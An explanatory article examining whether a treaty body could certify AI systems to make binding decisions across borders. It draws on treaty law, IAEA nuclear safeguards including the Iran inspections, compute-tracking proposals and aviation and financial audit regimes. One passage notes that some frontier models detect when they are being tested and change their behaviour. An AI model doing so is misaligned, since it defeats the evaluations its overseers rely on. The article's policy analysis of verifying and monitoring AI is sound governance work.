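# Could an international body certify AI systems whose authority crosses borders?

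## What an international certificate of AI authority would be

An international certificate of AI authority would be a formal finding, by an organisation that several states had created by treaty, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fit to make binding decisions in more than one country. As of December 2026, no organisation issues one. The closest idea in public debate is "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. People who use the phrase mostly want an inspectorate that would stop companies from building or releasing dangerous models. Certifying an AI to hold authority is less familiar, and the bodies with relevant experience have certified other things, such as aircraft and, occasionally, election winners.

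Authority here means the power to make decisions that other people must follow, or that everyone expects them to follow. This is different from being good at making decisions. A retired hydrologist may know better than anyone when a river's sluices should open, but the gatekeeper is still free to ignore her. Similarly, an AI that forecasts better than the water ministry has no authority until somebody puts it in charge, though its record is a good reason to do so.

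### Fitness and entitlement

A driving test produces a certificate of fitness, which is a finding that something meets a stated standard. The examiner watches the candidate park, turn and brake, checks her driving against a published list of faults, and passes or fails her. If she passes, she gets a licence to drive a car on the road. The licence does not let her direct traffic, however well she drives, and she becomes a bus driver only when a bus company hires her.

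An election gives the winner a right to govern without testing whether they are competent. The loser may be a much better administrator, but that gives them no claim to the office, because the right comes from the voters' choice. The official who declares the result issues a kind of certificate, which records whom the voters chose. An international body could similarly certify that the governments concerned had validly put an AI system in charge. Such a certificate might be useful, but it would not involve testing the software.

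Law often ties entitlement to fitness. Most countries let only a qualified pilot command an airliner, and a treaty could likewise provide that any AI holding the body's certificate may issue binding orders. Among the states that agreed to such a clause, the distinction between fitness and entitlement would largely cease to matter, since an AI would gain the power once certified. But the power would still come from those states' agreement, which matters a great deal in practice when the orders affect a state that never agreed.

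### Three things a body could certify

A certifier would also have to decide whether to certify a single AI system, the organisation that runs it, or a country's regulation of AI.

The choice of what to certify matters most when something changes, such as when a developer releases a new version. If the certificate covers the system, the body has to test the new version unless the standard allows for small changes. Otherwise, untested software will be making decisions. A certificate for the operator survives the update because it depends on things like staff training, record-keeping and whether someone on duty can switch the system off. However, a well-run organisation can hold a valid certificate while running a bad model. The body could also certify a country's system of regulation, which is called jurisdictional certification. It would examine the state's laws and its regulator, and one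 finding would cover every firm under them. This requires far fewer inspections, but withdrawing a certificate would punish a whole national industry for what may be one firm's failure.

### State consent and Article 34

Sovereignty is a state's claim to the final say within its own territory. Since there is no world legislature, states take on most of their international duties by agreeing to them, usually in treaties. When states create an organisation by treaty, known as a treaty body, it has the powers that the treaty gives it.

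The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets the general rules for treaties. Article 11 lists the ways a state can consent to a treaty, including signature, ratification (formal confirmation, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament) and accession (joining later). Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges its parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law to justify a failure to perform it.

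Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not create "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". A third state, or outside state, is one that has not joined the treaty. A second Vienna convention, of 1986, applies the same rule to treaties that involve international organisations. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the later convention, calls the rule "a fundamental principle of international law". It reports that the jurists who drafted the rule for the United Nations hardly argued over the principle and spent most of their debate on its consequences and exceptions.

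The exceptions are narrow. Article 35 lets a treaty place a duty on an outside state only if the parties intended that and the outside state accepts the duty expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because Article 36 presumes that an outside state agrees to a right the parties meant it to have unless something indicates otherwise. Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to become binding on outside states as custom, if states generally follow it as law. This has partly happened with the Convention itself. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but treats many of its rules as customary law.

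### A river through three states

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would apply to an AI. A river rises in state A, crosses state B and reaches the sea in state C, and each state has one large dam on it. Every morning an AI issues a schedule of how much water each dam should release, weighing electricity, irrigation and flood risk. A and B, but not C, belong to a treaty body that tested and certified the AI. The treaty obliges the operators of the dams in A and B to follow the schedule.

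In a dry August, the schedule requires A to release water that A's farmers want. A must comply, and under Article 27 it cannot justify a refusal by citing a domestic statute that gives its water minister the final decision. A might have tried to protect its August water when it joined by making a reservation, a declaration that changes or excludes a clause for one state. But if the treaty sets up an organisation, a reservation needs the acceptance of the organisation's competent organ unless the treaty provides otherwise. A can leave later, but only by the routes that the treaty or the Convention allows, and it must normally leave the whole treaty rather than drop one clause. While it remains a member, it can complain that the body skipped a required test or that the AI's orders went beyond what the treaty covers.

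B has the same duties as A, but a different worry, because its water comes from A. If A's operator holds back water that it must release under the schedule, B can complain that A has broken the treaty. B also has some protection if the other members amend the treaty to expand the AI's authority, for example to let it ration drinking water as well. Under the Convention's default rule, the amendment does not bind a member that does not accept it. The founding treaty can set a different rule, so B would be wise to read that clause before joining. If B had signed the treaty subject to ratification and not yet ratified it, B would have to refrain from acts that defeat the treaty's purpose, but it would not have to run its dam on the schedule.

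C can ignore all of it. Its dam operator need not follow the schedule, and its government need not recognise the certificate, even if C's own engineers think the AI is excellent. C could also accept the schedule in writing, for one season or permanently, if A and B agree to those terms. The treaty might also give every downstream state a right to six hours' warning before a large release. C could use that right without joining, provided it met any conditions the treaty attached, such as keeping a control room open at night.

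C generally cannot sue A and B for breaking a treaty it does not belong to, but it can complain of harm. Most international lawyers read customary law as already obliging states that share a river to use it equitably and to take care not to do their neighbours significant damage. If B's dam opens and floods a town in C, B cannot excuse itself by saying that a certified AI ordered the release, because C never agreed to be bound by the certificate. The certificate might still help B as evidence that it took reasonable care in choosing the system. Under Article 30, an older water-sharing treaty among all three states would still govern what A and B each owe C. A and B could not escape these duties by leaving the new body, because Article 43 preserves any obligation that a state has independently of the treaty it leaves.

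The flood reaches C whether or not C recognises the certificate. The AI decides how much water arrives, even though it has no legal authority in C. Article 34 protects C from new duties but does little about the effects of the AI's decisions, so C has to rely on river law and on lawsuits that may take years.

### Where "an IAEA for AI" came from

The comparison with the nuclear agency became prominent in 2023, largely through OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on 22 May, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", superintelligence being AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had already made the same call at a US Senate hearing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted. Under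 their proposal, any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. The agency would concentrate on threats to human existence and let national governments decide questions such as what an AI may say.

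That is a demanding plan for certifying fitness. The post offered much less on entitlement. It said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but added, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

Later proposals mostly kept to the first half, and none of those discussed here would put an AI in charge of anything. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) found that the proposals vary but generally describe an institution that would set and monitor safety standards and spread the benefits of AI. Some would have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. The paper also cautioned that the IAEA is weaker than its reputation, because it inspects and evaluates evidence but cannot itself punish a state. Enforcement depends on the UN Security Council and national governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes,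 2026), which concerns models that anyone can download and run, argues for an institution "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, working partly through checks built into chips.

By December 2026 governments had founded one new treaty organisation for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that in November China's foreign ministry announced that China had ratified the agreement, and spoke of practical cooperation and building capacity in poorer countries. The organisation's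 stated aims are cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. The RCC, a regional association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Certifying AI systems is not among these functions, though harmonised standards could one day give a certifier something to test against.

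Elsewhere, the idea had not gone beyond appeals. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification, so presumably none existed. No American or Chinese leader signed. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Meanwhile, the heads of leading AI companies were at the UN asking for regulation. *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026) quoted one of them, Dario Amodei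 of Anthropic, as believing that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

Nine governments and nine companies went a little further on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, independent third-party evaluation, and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format. The safety standards are still those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The declaration creates no international certifier, so A and B still have to rely on their own regulators.

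### Four questions

Existing bodies have certified nuclear declarations, aircraft and elections across borders, and each had to deal with some version of the river problem. Four questions help explain how they did it, and the same questions apply to the plans for AI.

1. Who consented? A and B did and C did not. Consent can also be thinner than it looks, as when a government signs a treaty that its parliament never ratifies.
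2. Whose certificates do others accept? Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's certificates without repeating the tests. C could recognise the AI's certificate tomorrow without joining the treaty body, and unless it had promised otherwise it could change its mind after the first flood.
3. Who can block a decision? A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that has enough votes to pass. If B holds one, the body may be unable to withdraw the AI's certificate after an accident that B would like to forget.
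4. Does the body's standing exceed that of the governments behind it? Standing is a body's claim that others should accept its decisions, and the claim may be legal, moral or a matter of trusted expertise. A and B cannot hand the body a legal power over C that they never had. Farmers in C may nonetheless trust its engineers more than they trust their own ministry, and it is far from obvious what, if anything, that trust entitles the body to do.

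## Nuclear safeguards: what the IAEA verifies and what it cannot

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with two main jobs, both listed in Article III of its Statute. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and it checks for diversion to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. Based on them, the agency publishes a finding each year, close to a certificate, on whether nuclear material in each state has stayed in peaceful use.

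Most states must accept these checks under a second agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the state's nuclear material. A state consents twice, first to the treaty and then to the agreement that lets inspectors in.

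### From declaration to conclusion

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also sends the agency the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, since a pipe missing from the drawings could carry material out unnoticed. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build. The older rule required it only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

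Each operator keeps a ledger of the nuclear material that comes in, goes out and remains, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors visit to check the figures by counting fuel assemblies and reading their serial numbers, weighing drums of powder, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Checking every item would take too long, so they check a random selection large enough to give a good chance of catching a false entry.

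Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the video has no gaps, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and if it is lost, inspectors have to measure the material again.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025). At the end of the year, staff in Vienna combine the ledgers, inspection results and other information, reach a conclusion on each state, and publish the results in a Safeguards Statement.

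### Counting plutonium

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel out of plutonium. On 1 January, inspectors confirm that it holds 120.0 kg. During the year it receives 400.0 kg and ships out 390.0 kg, so the ledger should show 130.0 kg on 31 December. The staff stop production, clean out the equipment and measure 128.8 kg. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

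(120.0 + 400.0 − 390.0) − 128.8 = 1.2 kg

A 1.2 kg shortfall can arise without theft, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement has some error. If the errors together have a standard deviation of 0.8 kg, chance alone would produce a shortfall of more than 1.3 kg about one year in twenty, so 1.2 kg is not alarming. If somebody had taken a full significant quantity, the shortfall would have been around 8 kg, or ten standard deviations, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

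The method works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements have a standard deviation of 1% of that, or 80 kg, the same test would raise an alarm only at a shortfall of about 130 kg, or sixteen significant quantities. At such plants inspectors balance the material accounts more often and depend heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that run continuously.

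The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report on Iran, records the agency's estimate that the country had 9,040.5 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. This total included 2,391.1 kg enriched up to 2%, 6,024.4 kg up to 5%, 184.1 kg up to 20% and 440.9 kg up to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%. The 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest.

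### Material that nobody declared

This accounting covers only material that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while passing its regular inspections. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also make short-notice visits to places with no declared material and wipe surfaces there to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

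For states with both agreements in force, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. Without the protocol, it can conclude this only for declared material. For 2025, the latest year with counts, the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working towards it for another 63 with both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the agency's Board of Governors in June.

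A fuller breakdown exists for 2024, when the agency applied safeguards in 190 states. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, summarised that year's Safeguards Statement by type of agreement:

| Agreement with the IAEA | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 137 | All material peaceful in 75; declared material peaceful in 61; no conclusion for 1 |
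| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 45 | Declared material peaceful in 31; no conclusion for 14 |
| Particular items only (states outside the NPT) | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities stayed peaceful, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
| NPT members with no comprehensive agreement in force | 3 | No conclusion |

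The agency drew no conclusion for fifteen states in the first two rows, mostly small countries with little or no nuclear material. These states still use an outdated form of the small quantities protocol, which excuses them from most checks. The agency has no particular reason to suspect them, but it drew no conclusion because it has not been able to check.

### No licence to run a reactor

National regulators license nuclear reactors and the people who run them, and a safeguards conclusion from the IAEA is not a license to operate. The IAEA also publishes safety standards and sends expert missions to states that invite them, but the national regulator still makes the licensing decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared the safeguards system with five arrangements for governing AI and found that safeguards divided authority between international and national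 bodies more clearly than any of the five.

IAEA safeguards check whether a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, not whether its reactors are safe. According to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, the agency has drawn the "broader conclusion" for Japan every year since 2004, meaning it found that the country's plutonium and uranium were in peaceful use. That includes 2011, when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after a tsunami.

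An AI agency modeled strictly on the IAEA would therefore certify much less than a system's fitness to make decisions. For the river AI, it might find that the system was running where A and B had said it was, and that nobody had diverted it to military work. Another body would still have to judge whether the dam schedules were good, and it would take a treaty to make anyone follow them.

### Who agreed to be inspected

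The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. All five have accepted some voluntarily, but the agency checks only selected facilities (ten in 2024, according to JAEA's summary), and the states may withdraw material from safeguards. So the countries with the largest arsenals undergo some of the lightest checks. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades, and Rost counts it as a serious weakness because those states have little control over how the five enforce the rules.

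India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so it does not oblige them to open their nuclear programmes to inspection. All three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not acknowledge its own. Their agreements with the IAEA cover only particular plants, equipment and fuel. Foreign suppliers often insisted on these checks before selling. An inspector can therefore verify imported uranium at an Indian power station but has no right to visit the reactor that makes plutonium for India's weapons.

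North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, and IAEA inspectors began work there in 1992. Their samples soon proved inconsistent with the plutonium North Korea had declared, which suggested that it had separated more than it admitted. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, but suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

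Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Lawyers still argue about whether North Korea met the conditions for withdrawal, partly because it claimed that its 1993 notice had only one day left to run. The inspectors did not come back after the three months. A treaty body for AI with a similar exit clause would have the same problem, since a state has the most reason to leave when inspectors have found something.

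### Iran since June 2025

Because Iran has stayed in the NPT, it is a better test of what the agency can do when a member stops cooperating. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, and the UN Security Council then imposed sanctions. As Wasil recounts, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still count its declared uranium, but they lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges.

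On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board of Governors an assessment titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). It concerned three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, where Iran had not credibly explained signs of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency linked the three places to a secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the 35-member Board voted that Iran was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. This was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades, according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026).

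The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The agency can report that it is no longer able to vouch for a state without knowing what the state has done. That distinction mattered here because other governments were deciding whether to attack.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The cancelled visits included one to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

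On 2 July 2025 a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the European Union (2025) repeated his point that a national law can create duties at home but not for the IAEA. The law of treaties supported them, but the agency has no police force, and Iran controlled access to its nuclear sites.

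Negotiation achieved more for a while. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and on 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). They had not returned to the bombed ones. The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding full compliance, with China, Niger and Russia voting against it and twelve members abstaining (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

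By early 2026 the agency was studying commercial satellite pictures. In February it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency could not tell from the pictures what the vehicles were carrying, and it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency again stopped its inspections. Inspectors returned to one site, the power plant at Bushehr, on 1 June.

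The Board voted again on 10 June 2026, by 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions. Its resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), deplored Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance over the previous year. It set no date for sending the Board's formal report on this to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a response. Hopes of progress rose briefly later that month, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

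The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The four countries said that inspectors were ready to go and that there was no technical reason to keep them out. The agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and nobody outside Iran had verified the 440.9 kg for a year and a half.

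No single member of the Board could have vetoed any of these resolutions. Iran lost every vote, but it could still stop the inspections by refusing to let inspectors in. The attackers had also stopped inspections, and one of them, the United States, was now among the governments demanding that inspections resume. The agency could refuse to vouch for Iran's uranium, as it did for 2025, and report what it did not know.

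People generally believed the IAEA's main findings, although Iran accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of partiality. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that this belief was not enough to prevent a war. He supports an IAEA for AI but expects that it would leave the hardest disputes between governments unresolved.

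### Weighing uranium and judging an AI

Even with full access, an AI inspectorate would have a harder job than the IAEA. The weight of plutonium does not depend on who measures it, so a nuclear inspector needs training and good instruments but does not need to run the plant better than its engineers do. Rost argues that the comparison with AI fails here, because checking an AI's abilities requires an inspector as capable as the system being inspected, while checking physical material does not. Tests can also show that a model has some ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. And unlike uranium, some frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

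The first part of this argument is too strong for tasks where later events show which answer was right. A hydrologist who could never match the river AI's forecasts can still compare ten years of them with river gauge readings. Many of the tasks an AI would have to do well to run dams can be checked this way, and an international body could test them without exceptionally talented staff.

Other parts of the job cannot be checked by measurement. In the dry August, the AI ordered A to release water that A's farmers wanted. Whether it was right depends on how much a harvest in A is worth compared with electricity in B or drinking water in C, and on how much risk of a shortage in September is acceptable. The examiner would have to follow the AI's reasons or trust it. Rare events are also hard to test. If fifty years of records contain two extreme floods, a system that handled both in simulation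 has been tested on only two such events.

Nuclear inspectors rely on judgement as well as counting. The IAEA uses it, sometimes over many years, to reach the "broader conclusion" that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme, but a secret enrichment plant needs a building, electricity and thousands of centrifuges, and it sheds particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton wipe. A hidden weakness in an AI model leaves no trace that inspectors can find as reliably, so an AI certifier would mostly lack this kind of physical evidence.

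### What counting chips would cover

Many proposals for AI therefore depend on finding something inspectors could count, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Brundage thinks the chip supply chain would be easier to watch than the nuclear one, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips and ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could visit the largest data centres and check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had smuggled out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

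The tools for verifying how computing power is used are uneven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty of them. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but that figure comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to evade detection. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster of chips, but not whether it is training an AI or simulating the climate.

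The most ambitious idea is a meter inside the chip. In one design, each chip has an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and it needs a new licence to continue. The design would put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter. Overall, Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. He also recommends that designers aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like an IAEA seal, because they cannot make hardware that would prevent tampering by a determined state.

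A chip inspectorate would also need a threshold equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity. The European Union's AI Act sets a rough one by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The 8 kg figure for plutonium comes from physics and does not change, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so any fixed number for AI would slowly become too high. Ansari adds that companies supplied the European figures themselves and that there was no independent technical means of checking them.

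Counting chips could still help a certifier identify developers whose models are large enough to need a certificate, including any who had not applied. Related hardware checks could confirm that the certified system is the one running, just as seals and cameras help confirm that nobody has swapped the material in a nuclear store. Suppose the river body tests the AI in March and records a digital fingerprint of its weights. If the computers in the control room produced the same fingerprint in August, A and B would know that nobody had replaced the model with a cheaper one.

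Neither check would show that the AI was fit when it passed in March. More computing power generally makes a model more capable, but inspectors can't infer from it whether the model will treat B's farmers reasonably. An inspectorate built around large data centres might also never notice the river AI, because a program that schedules three dams could probably run on a single rack of computers. Brundage thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres or the ten most capable models, but he expects much more trouble with the top hundred, let alone the top thousand.

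Inspections may also be too slow for AI. The 2016 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage suggests that a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, for instance if a company switched off a safety feature that was slowing the system down. A monthly visit would come too late. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might watch continuously instead, though he does not claim to know whether this would work. The body would then have to decide whether the auditors were fit for the job, which is the same kind of judgement it could not make by counting chips.

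## A plan to certify countries instead of AI systems

An international body could judge national regulators instead of AI systems. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify a country's regulation of AI and leave companies and their models to that country's regulator. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

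### From standard to import ban

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators and AI companies. Trager and colleagues sketched an example of a licensing system that the standards might require every country to have. A developer would need a licence to train or release any model that takes more than, say, 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Before starting, it would tell its regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need one too, and could not rent computing power to anybody unlicensed.

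Auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. A certificate would mean roughly that the country's regulator reliably applies the international minimum to AI companies on its territory. A small country that could not afford such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

The IAIO would have no power to punish a country that failed certification. Members would do that through trade, by admitting AI products only if every country in the AI supply chain had a certificate. They could also stop selling AI chips to uncertified countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, made the import ban one of the standards a country must meet. A member that kept importing AI products from an uncertified country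 would therefore risk its own certificate.

The ban is written into every member's law because punishing a rule-breaker is expensive, and each government would rather leave it to the others. The ban then applies by default, and members have to make an effort to lift it. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, others might drop the requirement too.

Suppose A and B join the IAIO and C does not. C runs its dam with an AI that a local company trained, and sells some of the electricity to B. If that electricity counts as a good made with AI, B must stop buying it, though C can go on running its dam as it likes. Nobody has tested C's AI, which may be better than the one A and B use.

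The plan does not specify how far "made with AI" would reach. The term obviously covers a chatbot, and it probably should not cover a shirt whose designer asked a chatbot for ideas. But so many office workers now use AI that a literal reading could cover a large share of world trade.

### Why countries, and why only civilian AI

The main reason to certify countries instead of AI systems is to protect secrets. To test a frontier model thoroughly, an inspector may need to see its internal workings and how the company trained it. Few governments would let inspectors from rival states see either. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under their plan, only the home regulator would need to see inside the model.

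This does not fully solve the problem, because the people who write the standards need technical knowledge too. A company that finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power will want to keep the method secret, but the IAIO would need to know about it to update its threshold. The IAIO might sometimes have to adopt a standard on one government's recommendation, without hearing the technical reasons.

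National regulators can also act faster, because they can penalise a company under domestic law without waiting for the Security Council, as the IAEA must. Countries could also meet the same minimum with different laws, so governments that disagree about matters like privacy would find the plan easier to accept.

The plan covers only civilian AI, partly because companies were ahead of governments. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Governments were already drafting rules for companies, and those rules could be harmonised. Arms control is slow and often fails, and the authors did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They hoped methods developed for companies would later be useful for armies, which buy much of their technology from the same suppliers.

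### Audits of aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, already audits countries in this way. Its auditors examine a state's aviation laws and operating rules, as well as practical matters such as how it licenses people and whether it fixes safety problems. ICAO publishes the results, but it does not license pilots or ground airlines itself.

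ICAO's member countries enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign countries against them and can bar all the airlines of a country that fails, even the careful ones. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the country that issued them meets ICAO's minimum. (Accepting another country's certificate for an aircraft design is a separate arrangement, which the Boeing 737 MAX crashes later strained.) Countries that do badly can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and the country resolved it.

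The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does much the same for shipping. It audits states but cannot punish them, though other countries may detain a non-compliant state's ships or refuse them entry to port. Even a foreign ship that has called at a non-compliant port may face inspections and delays at its next stop.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as grounds for optimism. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Audits can't explain much of this decline, since ICAO began its universal audit programme only in 1999, after decades of improvements in engines, radar and training. But aviation does show that nearly every government will let foreigners audit its regulator if its airlines need to land abroad.

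However, those governments had all joined ICAO. The best evidence on how an audit affects countries that never joined the body behind it comes from finance.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists its founding members as the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries, including Australia and Switzerland. Indonesia became its fortieth member in 2023. No treaty set it up, and its standards are formally only recommendations.

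The FATF nonetheless judges most of the world. Most non-members belong to regional bodies that have agreed to apply its forty recommendations and to audit one another. The audits cover both a country's laws and how well its authorities achieve eleven practical outcomes. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not improve, the FATF may put it on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses under the FATF's monitoring, and the black list is for those that are not cooperating.

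In February 2021 the FATF's grey list contained nineteen countries and territories, and its black list contained Iran and North Korea. None of them was an FATF member. Members can be grey-listed too, as Turkey was later in 2021 and South Africa was in 2023. But the members decide by consensus, so a country with allies among them is presumably harder to list.

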